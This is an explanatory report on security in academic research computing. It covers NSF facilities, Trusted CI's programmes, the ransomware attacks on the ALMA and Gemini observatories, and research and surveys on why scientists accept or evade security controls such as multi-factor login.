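# Security in academic research computing: which controls scientists accept and which they resist

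## How research computing is organised and secured

Research computing is the shared equipment scientists use to collect, store, move and analyse data: campus clusters, national supercomputers, fast networks, archives, and the computers that control telescopes, ships and laboratory instruments. In the United States it is usually called cyberinfrastructure, a term that also includes software and support staff. Most of it is meant to be shared by researchers at many institutions, often in several countries. Security controls, which are technical or organisational measures that limit or monitor what people do with a system or its data, reduce that openness to some degree. Scientists tolerate some controls, quietly avoid others, and have publicly opposed a few. AI companies face a similar problem with their own research staff, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make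 up a trained AI model) has a working copy of the model.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the research equipment in the United States. According to NSF's *JASON Report on Facilities Cybersecurity*, the agency's 18 major research facilities, which include telescopes, gravitational wave detectors and research ships, exist to supply data openly to scientists. There are also thousands of smaller projects, most of them at universities.

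### From a telescope to a colleague abroad

NOIRLab, the US national centre for optical and infrared astronomy, operates the Gemini North telescope in Hawaii, and a consortium of universities called AURA manages NOIRLab under an agreement with NSF (NOIRLab, 2023). Research agencies from six countries are partners in Gemini, and astronomers with observing time can connect from elsewhere. The operator is responsible for security, and NSF reviews the security plan but does not write it. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, studied this division of responsibility for NSF. It recommended keeping it, because a single set of rules would suit NSF's varied facilities badly and would lag behind the threats, and NSF agreed.

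The images then travel to a server in the astronomer's department. The university owns the network and formally owns the server, but the astronomer bought the server with grant money and decides which students and visitors get accounts. It is less clear who is responsible for the server's security. Adams, Avila and colleagues (2019), in *Trusted CI Experiences in Cybersecurity and Service to Open Science*, reported that every NSF project they had worked with relied to some degree on its host's ordinary IT and security policies. They also found that campuses are generally poorly placed to provide a full security programme for a large project with several member institutions. A small project's closest equivalent to an IT person may work for the university centrally and, as Peisert, Welch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open Science Cyber Risk Profile*, may not know that the project exists.

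For heavy computation, the astronomer gets time on a supercomputer at another university through an NSF programme called ACCESS. The host centre runs the machine and is responsible for it. ACCESS is open to registered users, but other facilities are more selective. Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski (2025), in *CISAF*, mention ZEUS, which admits only researchers whose proposals succeed in a yearly round, and projects with no public registration. Many shared systems use federated login, in which the user signs in at the home university's login page, the university confirms the user's identity, and the distant system grants access without issuing its own password. This is convenient, but it makes the centre's security depend partly on how well other institutions protect their accounts.

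The last person in the chain is the colleague in Chile, who works for a different employer under different law and needs the same files. No single office has authority over the whole chain, and no personnel department knows who is on the team. According to Welch (2021), in *Perspectives from 10 Years of NSF Science Cybersecurity*, researchers want to define their own teams, change them and share access without reference to institutional directories.

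Intruders can use researchers' access to other institutions to move between computing clusters. Peisert and colleagues describe an anonymised case in which attackers broke into a cluster at one university and noticed that its users had collaborators elsewhere. They used login details captured on that cluster to enter clusters at two more universities. Systems went down in waves, for days at a time, and the attackers got back into some because certain privileged users had not changed their credentials.

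### The principal investigator

The principal investigator (PI), the scientist who holds the grant, has the most practical say in how research computing is organised and secured. The money usually goes formally to the university, but the PI won it and chooses what equipment to buy and which students, postdocs and programmers to hire. A central IT office that dislikes a laboratory's server often did not pay for it and has little bargaining power. NSF policy also favours this independence. Welch, who directed the NSF-funded security centre Trusted CI at the time, summarised the policy as "project autonomy and incentives".

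Time matters as well as money. Projects tend to last three to five years, so waiting a few weeks for a security review is a real loss to a PI whose next grant depends on publications. Welch described the resulting culture clash with campus security offices as "conservative versus publish or perish".

In a company, by contrast, the firm typically owns the machines and uses its personnel records to decide who has an account, and a security chief can take a dispute to a manager with authority over both sides. Liang and colleagues note that commercial systems have larger budgets and closer monitoring, while academic ones often depend on small, time-limited grants and a handful of technical staff. Adams and colleagues cite a study of US Department of Energy laboratories that put security at around 0.5% of the total budget. For a project with ten staff, that share would pay for roughly a twentieth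 of one person's time.

### What open science has to protect

Security specialists sort harms into three kinds: loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), of integrity (someone alters data) and of availability (the system or data cannot be used). Banks and hospitals worry a great deal about confidentiality, but astronomers and geologists intend to publish most of their data. In *Cybersecurity for Science*, Welch (2021) argues that integrity is often what matters most for open science, because other researchers and governments build on the results and scientists in contested fields need to be able to answer accusations of tampering. Welch calls it a myth that scientists who plan to publish their data need no security.

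Losing availability is clearly harmful when scientists are observing an event that will not happen again. Peisert and colleagues give the example of the Zadko telescope in Western Australia, which came under attack in 2017 just as signs of a neutron star merger arrived. Ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, works on open data as well as secret data because the owner still needs the files. The University of California, San Francisco paid $1.14 million after ransomware hit its COVID-19 research.

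Research computing still needs some secrecy. Teams hold back data until they have checked them, companies lend proprietary material, and medical or economic studies contain personal records. At SPHERE, an NSF-funded testbed where researchers run security experiments, Liang and colleagues ranked a leak of experimental data as the worst loss, above deletion, corruption and interruption, because nobody can undo a leak. Secrecy usually ranks lower than this, but the work a facility does can change the order. Where secrecy does rank lower, scientists will see a control that protects it but causes downtime as a bad trade, and they may well be right.

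### Trusted CI

Trusted CI grew out of a shortage of people who understand both security and science. In 2010 and 2011, representatives of 35 major NSF-funded projects met at two workshops to explore a software institute for security. According to Adams and colleagues, the participants concluded that they needed access to expertise more than new software. Projects were handling risks haphazardly and unknowingly reinventing basic solutions. The organisers sent NSF an unsolicited proposal, and in 2012 NSF funded the Center for Trustworthy Scientific Cyberinfrastructure, which later became Trusted CI. NSF designated it the NSF Cybersecurity Center of Excellence under a 2015 call for proposals. The current award provides $6 million a year until September 2029. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, now leads the centre's staff, who come from seven institutions.

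Trusted CI's basic form of help is the engagement, in which its staff work with one project on one security problem. The two sides first agree a written plan that sets the scope, timetable, people and expected result. The staff then help to write a security programme, review an existing one, or examine software for flaws. According to Trusted CI's *Annual Report for Project Year 5*, an engagement with Tapis, a software platform for research computing, found four significant vulnerabilities. A review of Globus Auth, a login service, found none but produced recommendations.

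Trusted CI presents itself as a partner rather than an auditor, so projects can choose not to follow its advice. Adams and colleagues repeatedly saw projects that had no dedicated staff or security budget and, as a result, often could not carry out any of the recommendations. Trusted CI began asking about budgets on its application form and stopped taking on projects whose management would not commit to a plan.

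Adams and colleagues also argue that only part of research computing is a special case. Research projects run email, web browsers, web servers and file sharing like any office, and standard controls work on those. Established practice may not exist for a system such as a telescope's controls, so the project has to reason from its own risks, which takes time and expertise. They advise applying standard controls as far as possible and keeping that analysis for the rest. Peisert and colleagues assert, without having measured it, that basic hygiene (backups, software updates, no default passwords, limited access) makes up about 80% of good security. If that is even roughly right, "our work is different" is a good objection to only a minority of controls.

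#### The risk profile

The *Open Science Cyber Risk Profile* is a catalogue that a principal investigator and a security specialist can work through together. It starts from assets, the things a project needs to do its science. For each asset, it lists concerns (what could go wrong with it), consequences (what that would do to the project) and avenues of attack. In one real case it describes, a physics laboratory and a materials laboratory had instrument computers that were reachable through Windows Remote Desktop. Intruders used the computers to hide their location while they ran frauds on dating websites, then deleted all the data on one of them to hide what they had done. The asset was the instrument controller, the concern was data loss, and the consequences were lost research time and a damaged reputation.

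In *The Open Science Cyber Risk Profile*, Peisert and Welch (2017) explain why they started with assets rather than attackers. Scientists who think nobody would target them tend to see security as an administrative hindrance, and security staff have little experience of unique instruments. Scientists know which instrument or dataset their project cannot lose, while even specialists struggle to predict attackers. However, the profile does not estimate how likely each problem is, so each project must do some of the hardest work in setting priorities itself.

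#### The Framework

The Trusted CI Framework applies to whole organisations. It has four "pillars" and sixteen requirements, which Trusted CI calls Musts.

| Pillar | Musts, in brief |
|---|---|
| Mission Alignment | 1. Fit security to the organisation's mission. 2. Identify stakeholders and obligations. 3. Document information assets. 4. Classify them. |
| Governance | 5. Involve leaders in decisions. 6. Settle formally who may accept a risk. 7. Appoint a security lead. 8. Cover everyone with access to, or authority over, the assets. 9. Adopt, explain and enforce policies. 10. Evaluate and refine the programme. |
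| Resources | 11. Provide adequate resources. 12. Keep a security budget. 13. Assign staff. 14. Identify outside help. |
| Controls | 15. Adopt a baseline set of controls. 16. Add or substitute controls where warranted. |

Only the last two Musts concern controls. Welch said this was because Trusted CI's assessments routinely found the biggest problems "upstream of technology", in funding, personnel and governance. Musts 6 and 16 are probably the useful ones for a scientist who objects to a particular control. Must 16 lets an organisation replace a baseline control with another that deals with the risk and serves the mission better. Must 6 establishes who has the authority to accept a risk. Liang and colleagues find the Framework valuable but high-level, with no step-by-step way to analyse threats, and offer their own method as a complement.

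Organisations adopt the Trusted CI Framework in groups. According to Trusted CI, they attend monthly three-hour workshops for six months and finish with a validated assessment and a strategic plan. By September 2024, 13 of the 14 major facilities on its list had done this, and the last, the ATLAS and CMS detectors at CERN, planned to join in 2025. The Ocean Observatories Initiative, an NSF facility, reports that it scored higher on most of the core requirements in a second assessment in 2025. This is good evidence that facility managers will adopt a flexible scheme when someone helps them with it, but weak evidence about the researchers who then have to work under the controls. Trusted CI's surveys and interviews are more informative about those researchers.

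### Two attacks on observatories

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA) is a radio observatory in Chile with European, North American and East Asian partners. Ibsen (2023), its head of computing, describes a ransomware attack on the observatory in *Joint ALMA Observatory Update 2023*. The attack began at about 3 a.m. on 29 October 2022, at the start of a four-day weekend. Staff noticed it about three hours later and contained it within the day. By then, ransomware of a type associated with the Hive group had encrypted file systems and removed storage volumes. The attackers got in through the observatory's remote-access VPN, most likely with someone's username and password. Ibsen could not give more detail because the attack had encrypted or deleted several of the logs.

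The cyberattack hit ALMA's communication and operational computers and forced it to stop observing, according to ESO's *ALMA Update on the Recovery from Cyberattack* (2022). NRAO's *ALMA’s Recovery from October 29 Cyberattack* (2022) reports that the attackers did not compromise the antennas or any scientific data. ALMA restarted observations 48 days after suspending them (ALMA, 2022). It moves its antennas between layouts over the year, and it told users that, even after the restart, it would not return to the two most compact layouts in that observing cycle (ALMA, 2022). Top-graded projects could carry over to the next cycle.

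Observations of a gamma-ray burst cannot be postponed, because its afterglow fades. An exceptionally bright burst, GRB 221009A, had gone off less than three weeks before the attack, and a team was following its afterglow with ALMA. *The Radio to GeV Afterglow of GRB 221009A* (2023) has a gap in its ALMA measurements from about day 15 to day 75, which it attributes to the shutdown. Another observatory, NOEMA, took only two measurements at a similar frequency during the gap.

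Ibsen's list of preventive measures after the attack included multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password or key, such as a phone prompt or a hardware key. With MFA on the VPN, a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The list also included monitoring endpoints, meaning individual laptops and servers. A common tool for this is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on a machine, reports it centrally and can block or isolate the machine. Ibsen wanted people to have only the access they need, and planned to require yearly training for access. But ALMA's users around the world need to reach systems inside its private network to operate and maintain the observatory, and Ibsen acknowledged that security and operational convenience require "constant active balancing".

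NOIRLab detected its own incident on 1 August 2023. It suspended observing at Gemini North and shut down the Gemini computer systems as a precaution. Gemini South, the twin telescope in Chile, was already closed for engineering work and stayed closed. On 29 September NOIRLab (2023) announced that both telescopes were taking data again. It did not say how many nights were lost, but the dates imply an interruption of up to 59 days at Gemini North. In October the observatory was still turning away certain kinds of proposal, according to NOIRLab's *Cyber Incident Update for Astronomy Community* (2023). Gemini Observatory acknowledged in its *Status Notes* that the shutdown had affected programmes whose targets came early in the season.

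Part of the disruption came from NOIRLab's own precautions. By 9 August it had also disconnected the network that serves two other telescopes in Chile, the Víctor M. Blanco and SOAR. Astronomers could no longer observe with them remotely, so staff on the mountain took the observations instead. Both telescopes were still working in restricted modes when Gemini reopened.

According to Trusted CI's records, NOIRLab joined a Framework cohort for security planning in the first half of 2022, more than a year before the attack. Joining did not prevent the attack, but it may have helped NOIRLab respond quickly or recover sooner. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this by, since NOIRLab told astronomers that its investigation limited what it could share about its controls and findings.

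## Why researchers accept or evade a control: the theoretical accounts

A second login factor might well have stopped the attack on ALMA. It would also have added a few seconds to every legitimate login, and a control protects very little if people bypass it. Security researchers usually explain evasion by how much effort a control takes, who benefits from it, or how pointless it seems to the people who have to follow it. Academics sometimes raise a different kind of objection, that a control interferes with how scholarship ought to work. Most research on effort and incentives comes from companies and consumers, so applying it to scientists involves some guesswork.

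### The compliance budget

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. They found that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits for themselves and, as they see it, for the organisation. The compliance budget is the limited effort a person will put into security before cutting corners. Every control uses up some of it, leaving less for later ones. Beautement and colleagues argue that managers should manage this budget as carefully as a financial one.

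Effort includes physical and mental work, delays, failed attempts and having to restart an interrupted task, according to Sasse's slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. Sasse says the effort people perceive matters more than the effort an observer would measure. A ten-second prompt in the middle of a difficult analysis may therefore reduce goodwill more than a full minute at the start of the day. The workarounds Sasse lists include toy dipping birds that stop a screen from locking. More seriously, over the longer term people stop working with outside organisations, or leave.

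Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, give a better idea of how common evasion is, drawing on 126 interviews at an energy company with staff in the US and the UK, and on a survey with 1,256 responses. Half of the interviewees shared passwords so that colleagues could access systems they needed for work, because changing the permissions "would take ages". Fifty-three percent had put data they considered sensitive on personal, unencrypted USB drives.

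One survey question described a team with a deadline, some of whose members could not open restricted files and would have to wait about a week for access. The most common answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the files to the whole group. The people who chose it rated its severity four out of five, so they knew it was a serious breach. In the comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the security risk as only a possibility. Scientists with a proposal deadline are in much the same position.

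Research computing probably makes the problem worse, because the controls come from several institutions. An astronomer may have to satisfy a university, a supercomputing centre and an observatory. Each can regard its own demands as modest, and nobody adds them up. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) compares people who issue security advice to villagers who overgraze a shared pasture.

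If this account is right, scientists will sometimes reject an easy and sensible control only because it arrived last. Removing an old control, such as a pointless password change, should also make them more willing to accept a new one. But nobody knows how large the budget is, whether it recovers overnight, or how much habit reduces the effort of a familiar task. The theory also becomes circular if the only sign of an exhausted budget is that people have stopped complying, because then no observation could count against it. A fair test would add or remove one control, leave the others alone, and see whether compliance with the others changed.

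### Who pays and who bears the loss

Herley argues that users who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. The advice protects them from the direct losses of an attack, but following it takes effort. The "externalities" in the paper's title refers mainly to this effort. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. Even a perfect defence would have to take less than 0.98 seconds per user per day to save more time than it used.

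Advice on avoiding phishing, in which a fake website or message tricks people into giving up a password, looks even worse on this reckoning. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Users also had little money at stake. US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if they reported the loss within two days, and banks seemed to absorb almost all losses. Herley concluded that the advice took too much effort for the benefit users got, not that it was useless.

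Herley was writing about consumers, whom nobody can discipline for a weak password. Employers can impose penalties, and *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations*, a 2020 review, accordingly describes employees' attitudes as depending on the benefit of complying, the cost of complying and the cost of not complying. On this view, a person complies with a control when

*B* + *qS* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit they expect for themselves, *q* is the chance that someone catches them breaking the rule, *S* is the penalty, and *C* is their personal cost.

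If a login step takes 15 seconds and a researcher completes it eight times a day, they spend about 7.3 hours on it over 220 working days. Requiring the step only once a day would reduce that to 55 minutes.

Now suppose that the researcher's account is a way into a cluster with 1,000 users, and that a break-in would make each of them lose a 40-hour week. If there is no penalty for skipping the step and the researcher counts only their own lost week, doing it for eight logins a day is worthwhile only if this cuts the yearly chance of a break-in by about 18 percentage points. For one login a day, 2.3 points would be enough. If we count everyone's lost week, the step is worthwhile for eight logins a day even if it cuts the chance by only about 1 in 5,500. A control can therefore be well worth using for the facility as a whole but not for the individual researcher.

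Something like this happened in the university break-ins described earlier, where attackers used login details from one cluster to enter two others. Much of the damage fell on people who had no say in how carefully the first cluster's users protected their accounts. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts that scientists will be fairly willing to back up their own data but less willing to make an effort to protect a system whose failure would mostly hurt others.

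Penalties could in principle make up the difference, but only if people expect to face them. Kirlappos and colleagues say that organisations rarely carry out their threats. At one company they mention, breaking any of the main security rules was officially grounds for instant dismissal, but enforcing this would have meant dismissing half the workforce every month.

Evidence from education is similar. Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions*, surveyed 375 US school and university educators who had used teaching tools that their institutions did not provide. Of these, 107 had received formal warnings, and only 33 had changed what they did. The survey left out anyone whom the rules had deterred from the start, so it probably understates the effect of sanctions, and it concerned teaching, where the stakes are different. Still,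 sanctions seem unlikely to deter principal investigators with their own grant money more than they deterred these educators.

A system that refuses any login without a second factor does not need penalties to make researchers use one. The inequality then applies to the remaining workarounds, such as staying logged in for days or borrowing a colleague's session.

The main objection to the cost-benefit account is that people may not calculate in this way. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested this with 150 online workers and a simulated bank account that paid up to $5 in real money. They told participants the chance that a hack would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how far two-factor login would reduce it (by 50% or 90%). Only about half of the choices were optimal after the researchers priced in the time spent logging in. Participants did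 better when the risk was high. In the medium-risk games, 58% chose well the first time and 69% the second.

Participants' earlier behaviour explained about 35% of the variation in their decisions, while knowing how long the login would take explained roughly 15%. They tended to stick with their first choice. Login time and risk influence people, but habit seems to matter more, even when people are given figures for the risks, which scientists almost never have. A facility that turns on a control when it first issues an account may meet less resistance than one that adds the same control five years later.

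### Workaround breach

In *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud*, Arenas, Atkins and colleagues (2019) discuss planning secure environments for sensitive data at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They wanted to guard against accidents, deliberate attacks and "workaround breach", in which a well-meaning researcher gets round a control to make the work easier, for instance by copying a dataset to a personal laptop. They thought this was a particular danger with researchers, who often have the technical skill to do it.

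Arenas and colleagues also include effort in their explanation, but they put more weight on whether a control makes sense to the person under it. People who have met many needlessly strict or ineffective controls come to see security as an obstacle to get past. Over-classification, or treating data as more sensitive than they are, produces such controls. They say that it reduces productivity and discourages researchers from joining projects, and that systematic over-classification increases the risk to the data. They are also concerned about under-classification, because a leak could bring legal penalties and lead the public to withdraw consent for researchers to use personal data at all.

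Some invented numbers show when the stricter choice would increase risk. Suppose a dataset has a 3% chance of leaking in a year on an ordinary managed server, 1% in a closed environment, and 10% once somebody has copied it to a laptop. If nobody copies data off the ordinary server, moving to the closed environment reduces the overall risk only if fewer than about 22% of teams copy their data out. Over-classification can therefore raise risk, depending on how many people evade the control and how much more exposed the copies are. Arenas and colleagues give no figures for either. They assume workaround breach in their design, which is reasonable for planning a system but does not tell us how often it happens.

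A control can also look pointless when it isn't. Some employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed believed that a Windows password protected the files on a lost laptop, or that nobody could recover deleted data from a USB drive. Scientists usually know more about computers, and they may know exactly how sensitive a dataset is, but they can still misjudge what an intruder could do with the machine that holds it.

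Explaining the purpose of a control should help if this account is correct. Kirlappos and Sasse cite research showing that even employees who break some policies act responsibly when they recognise a risk and the burden on them is reasonable. Arenas and colleagues recommend training, controls proportionate to the sensitivity of the data, and small obstacles to risky behaviour, even if a determined user could get past them. They also want the secure environment to be pleasant enough that researchers choose it. They consider the institution morally responsible for breaches by researchers who avoid its facilities, even when doing so violates its policy.

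Explaining a policy does not help, however, when people have no workable way to comply with it. At the energy company, some employees copied files to laptops because their network drives were full, or used unencrypted USB drives because the encrypted ones were too small. A laboratory whose approved storage cannot hold its microscope images has the same problem, even if its members understand the policy well.

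### Objections of principle

Academics may think a control is wrong even when it takes no time and has an obvious purpose. Academic freedom is the principle that scholars can decide what to study, how to study it and what to publish without interference from their employer or the government. Shared governance means that the faculty has a real part in running the university. Scientists also have a duty to share results so that others can check them and build on them.

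The academic freedom objection applies most clearly to monitoring, because software that records which files a scholar opens might discourage work on a sensitive subject even if nobody reads the records. Shared governance concerns who made the decision, so a professor might accept the same software from a faculty committee but refuse it from an administrator who consulted nobody. The duty to share is a reason to oppose rules that let a sponsor veto publication or that exclude foreign collaborators. University of California faculty objected to monitoring software on principle, and other scientists could raise such objections to almost any control that monitors people or restricts publication.

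Making a control faster would do little to answer objections like these, but limiting who can read the records or holding a faculty vote might. Researchers who think a rule is illegitimate will probably also object in public, because they want it changed, whereas those who want to save time have good reason to keep quiet about a workaround.

Arenas and colleagues touch on this when they attribute "a high degree of cultural autonomy" to academic users. They say that people never follow institutional policies perfectly in the open, dispersed cultures that creative research needs. This describes how academics behave but does not establish that they have a right to refuse. Arenas and colleagues also use openness to argue for security. They say that because research institutions have to be open about which datasets they hold, they should assume that attackers know too and choose controls that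 work anyway.

Principled objections are hard to take at face value because people with other complaints can easily adopt them. Someone who dislikes slow software will persuade more colleagues in a faculty meeting by calling it surveillance than by calling it annoying. Academic freedom also protects a scholar's own choices about research, but it is much less clear that it entitles anyone to risk patients' records or a cluster that a thousand other people use.

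### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts overlap a good deal. All of them predict that researchers will dislike a slow control that has no visible purpose and is imposed without consultation. They differ on controls with only one fault.

| Control | Compliance budget | Cost-benefit | Workaround breach | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quick logins a day, for a purpose everyone understands | Resistance, especially from people with many other controls | Resistance, unless users gain personally or expect a penalty | Little resistance | Little resistance |
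| One quick login a day, on top of many older controls | Resistance | Little resistance if users gain even slightly | Little resistance if the purpose is clear | Little resistance |
| Monitoring software that nobody notices running | Little resistance | Little resistance, unless users fear what it will reveal | Little resistance | Open opposition |
| A fast closed environment for data that the team thinks harmless | Little resistance | Little resistance | Quiet copying | Opposition if it restricts publication |

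The most useful evidence would come from changing one feature of a control at a time. If complaints about a login step mostly stop when it is required only once a day, researchers probably objected to the effort. If complaints about monitoring software continue after engineers have shown that it doesn't slow anything down, an objection on principle becomes more likely, although researchers who distrust the engineers would also keep complaining.

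Real cases are seldom so clear-cut, and some leave more evidence than others. Principled opposition is recorded in open letters and committee minutes, but a researcher who copies a dataset to a laptop to save effort leaves no record unless the laptop goes missing or the researcher admits it to an interviewer. Public disputes will therefore tend to make principle look more important, and effort less important, than they are in everyday practice.

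## Surveys and interviews with science projects

Surveys and interviews can reveal some of the everyday evasion that public disputes leave out. Between 2016 and 2022 Trusted CI, sometimes with partners, repeatedly asked people who build and run research computing about their security. Hardly anyone was hostile to security in general. Many wanted more of it than they could afford, and the complaints were mostly about particular controls, especially ones that made it harder to log in. But few respondents were scientists who only use the systems, and people who talk to a security centre have some reason to make their habits sound good.

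### Who answered

For *The State of the Scientific Software World*, Adams, Avila and colleagues (2021) interviewed developers of widely used scientific software. They looked for programs that attackers could easily reach, such as those with a web page open to the internet. They approached nine projects and interviewed six, including the Ohio Supercomputer Center's Open OnDemand and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. Each team answered written questions and shared some of its code before its interview. The interviews took about an hour and a half on average.

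The interviewers concentrated on projects that had already worked with Trusted CI, and let their contacts choose the interviewees. They acknowledge that this may have favoured teams interested in security. If so, the weaknesses they found are probably at least as common in other projects, while the good practices may be less common.

*Scientific Data Security Concerns and Practices* (Adams, Avila and colleagues, 2020) has the largest sample. They surveyed 111 people in April and May 2020 about the trustworthiness of scientific data, a term they deliberately left undefined. They recruited mostly through mailing lists for people in research computing, and most respondents worked in IT support. Respondents could choose several roles, but only 39% described themselves as users of scientific data and 31% as creators. Ten respondents disagreed that protecting trustworthiness was important, but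 nine of them gave written answers that implied the opposite, so they had probably misread the scale. These nine were about 8% of the people who answered the question, which is a reason not to read much into small differences elsewhere in the survey.

Trusted CI also ran a benchmarking survey, in which organisations rather than individuals reported on their security. The 2017 round had 20 responses. Fifteen came from NSF's large facilities, which then numbered 25, according to Science Gateways' *2017 Community Survey and NSF Summit Reports Now Available* (2018). The survey covered the large facilities well but included almost none of the thousands of smaller projects.

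Security staff and scientists can want different things. In early 2019 the security representatives of the major facilities discussed a draft of NSF's guide for running such facilities. Many hoped for more prescriptive cybersecurity guidance than it contained, according to Trusted CI's *Annual Report for 2019 / Project Year Four*. JASON later advised NSF against such rules. A security officer with little authority over scientists might well welcome a rule from the funder because it would settle arguments the officer would otherwise lose, but the scientists might be less pleased.

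### What teams adopted without a fight

All six software projects kept their code in version control, which records every change and who made it. They also tracked bugs in a dedicated system and used standard libraries for cryptography instead of inventing their own. Most wrote in modern languages such as Python, which prevent some of the memory errors that attackers exploit in older languages like C.

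These practices improve security, but developers have other reasons to like them. Version control lets a programmer undo a mistake, and a standard library saves the team from writing some difficult code. Adams and colleagues suggest that GitHub, where many projects keep their code, may have encouraged version control. This fits the cost-benefit account, in which people readily adopt a control that makes their own work easier. They may not think of it as a control.

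One of the projects opened every proposed change to public comment, then held a vote among approved contributors. The developers accepted this check on their own work even though it is fairly slow. They run the process themselves, and it can catch ordinary bugs as well as malicious code.

The benchmarking surveys show a rapid increase in multi-factor authentication:

| Year | Responses | From large facilities | Organisations using MFA |
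|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 27 | 9 | 22% |
| 2017 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| 2019 | 23 | 14 | about 75% |

Some of the jump in MFA use between 2016 and 2017 may come from a change in who answered. Large facilities supplied a third of the responses in 2016 and three quarters in 2017. About six of the 27 organisations that responded in 2016 (22%) used MFA. If all six were large facilities, two thirds of the large facilities and none of the smaller projects used it that year. The same rates would have given 50% in 2017, even if nobody had newly adopted MFA. This assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the mix of respondents could matter. The further rise by 2019 is harder to explain this way because the share of large facilities fell, but it was small, from 12 of 20 organisations to about 17 of 23.

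The figures also count organisations rather than people. A facility could report using MFA even if only its administrators had to use it, and the percentages don't measure whether users welcomed it.

By 2019 every organisation that responded had a security programme or was setting one up. The average security budget rose from 6.8% of the IT budget in 2017 to 7.5% in 2019. (The Department of Energy figure given earlier is a share of the total budget, so the two are not comparable.)

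People who run a formal security programme do not necessarily approve of its contents. *The Trusted CI Broader Impacts Project Report* (Dopheide, Zage and Basney, 2018) shows that, of 20 survey respondents in 2017, ten had adopted the Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ten used Trusted CI's own guide. That summer, the survey's authors gave a talk called *Beyond the Beltway* at the NSF Cybersecurity Summit, a yearly meeting that Trusted CI organises for security staff and scientists from NSF projects. The talk covered problems with NIST's approaches and "healthier alternatives" for NSF science. Trusted CI had its own guide to promote, but its staff also knew the facilities well.

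In 2019 Trusted CI, which helps teams for free, asked its former clients how likely they were to recommend it to others. Of the 31 who responded, 27 chose "extremely likely" and the other four chose the next option down. These clients had all applied for help and could ignore the advice, so we can't infer from their enthusiasm how they would react to a compulsory control.

In the 2020 survey, 58 of the 111 respondents said they would use additional tools to protect their data if they had more guidance, resources or support, 46 said they might, and seven said they would not. In the comments, people worried about money, staff time and tools that were hard to use. One asked for a cheap and "friendly" audit whose results would not go to funding agencies. That seems reasonable, since a team has a reason to hide its weaknesses if it expects an honest answer to count against its next grant.

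### What nobody had time for

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how they might do it and what the damage would be. In most of the six software projects, Adams and colleagues found no threat modelling, either as a formal exercise or as an informal conversation about which parts of the system were most at risk. Nearly all the projects also had no one responsible for security, so people dealt with problems as they came up. Several developers said they had too much to do already, and people on most of the projects without a project manager wished they had one.

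Most teams tested whether their software worked, but only a minority tested whether it was secure. One used fuzz testing, which feeds a program random input to see whether it breaks. Two had once paid outsiders to try to break in. *The State of the Scientific Software World* is less clear about code review. One passage says projects almost never reviewed their code internally or had outsiders audit it, but another says most reviewed new contributions. Perhaps teams reviewed new code but seldom went back over old code.

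Most groups said their developers had never had any formal security training. Commercial courses cost several thousand dollars and take developers away from writing software for a few days. Some teams did not expect the training to be useful or could not find any that suited them.

The interviewers attribute much of this to budgets. Grants include little or no money for security, and project leaders often see a dollar spent on security as a dollar less for science. Adams and colleagues argue that this is mistaken because adding security late can take more time and money than building it in from the start, but they give no figures. Even if they are right, the savings may come after a three-year grant has ended and go to someone else, so the project leaders could be right within a single grant.

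Milewicz, Carver and colleagues wrote in *A Secure Future for Open-Source Computational Science and Engineering* (2022) that they knew of no reported attack that had used research software, systems or data as its main route in. They expected this to change as scientists relied on more open-source code. They also listed questions they thought still needed research, including how to encourage scientists to adopt security tools and how those tools affect the speed and openness of research software.

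A few of the interviewed projects believed they already had all the tools and help they needed. Adams and colleagues thought this confidence came from never having had a serious incident, which could be luck. Outside checks don't always correct such confidence. One project's central IT office at its institution audited its work and found nothing wrong. The interviewers said this was so rare that they suspected the audit was incomplete or censored, though they had no direct evidence.

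Much larger organisations also complained that they had too few people. For *Findings of the 2022 Trusted CI Study*, Adams, Gunter and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at four NSF major facilities: the IceCube neutrino observatory, NOIRLab, the Ocean Observatories Initiative and the US Academic Research Fleet. Asked what one thing they would change about their organisation, staff at all four chose funding for at least one full-time employee who worked only on security. NOIRLab's staff gave this answer the year before the attack that closed Gemini North. Staff at one facility that already had a dedicated specialist said that this had improved security and relieved colleagues who used to do the work on top of their own jobs.

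Respondents to the 2017 benchmarking survey gave similar answers, most often wishing for bigger budgets and more advanced security technology, according to Dopheide and colleagues. *Cybersecurity Budgets* (Russell, Cowles and Jackson, 2016) reports that the 2015 Summit recommended research into how to tell whether a project's security spending is sufficient and in balance with its scientific mission.

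These answers suggest that much of what looks like resistance is a lack of staff, although people who work in security or IT can be expected to want money for it. A team with nobody to install updates and a team that objects to them on principle will both be late with them, but hiring someone would help only the first team.

### Controls that people avoid

All six software projects used two-factor authentication where GitHub or their institution required it. Few used it where they had a choice, for example on a VPN that gave access to special systems. Developers on one project said they would rather not use it at all, and that people in their field commonly avoided it where they could. The claim about the field is one team's impression, and Adams and colleagues do not name the field or report the reasons. The attack on ALMA came through a VPN a year later.

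Developers who disliked the second factor still used it when it was required to log in, and no one appears to have given up GitHub to avoid it. A facility that asks its users whether they would like two-factor login may therefore get a more negative answer than their later behaviour would justify. The 58 people who said they would adopt more tools may just as easily have overstated their willingness, because nobody checked whether they did adopt them.

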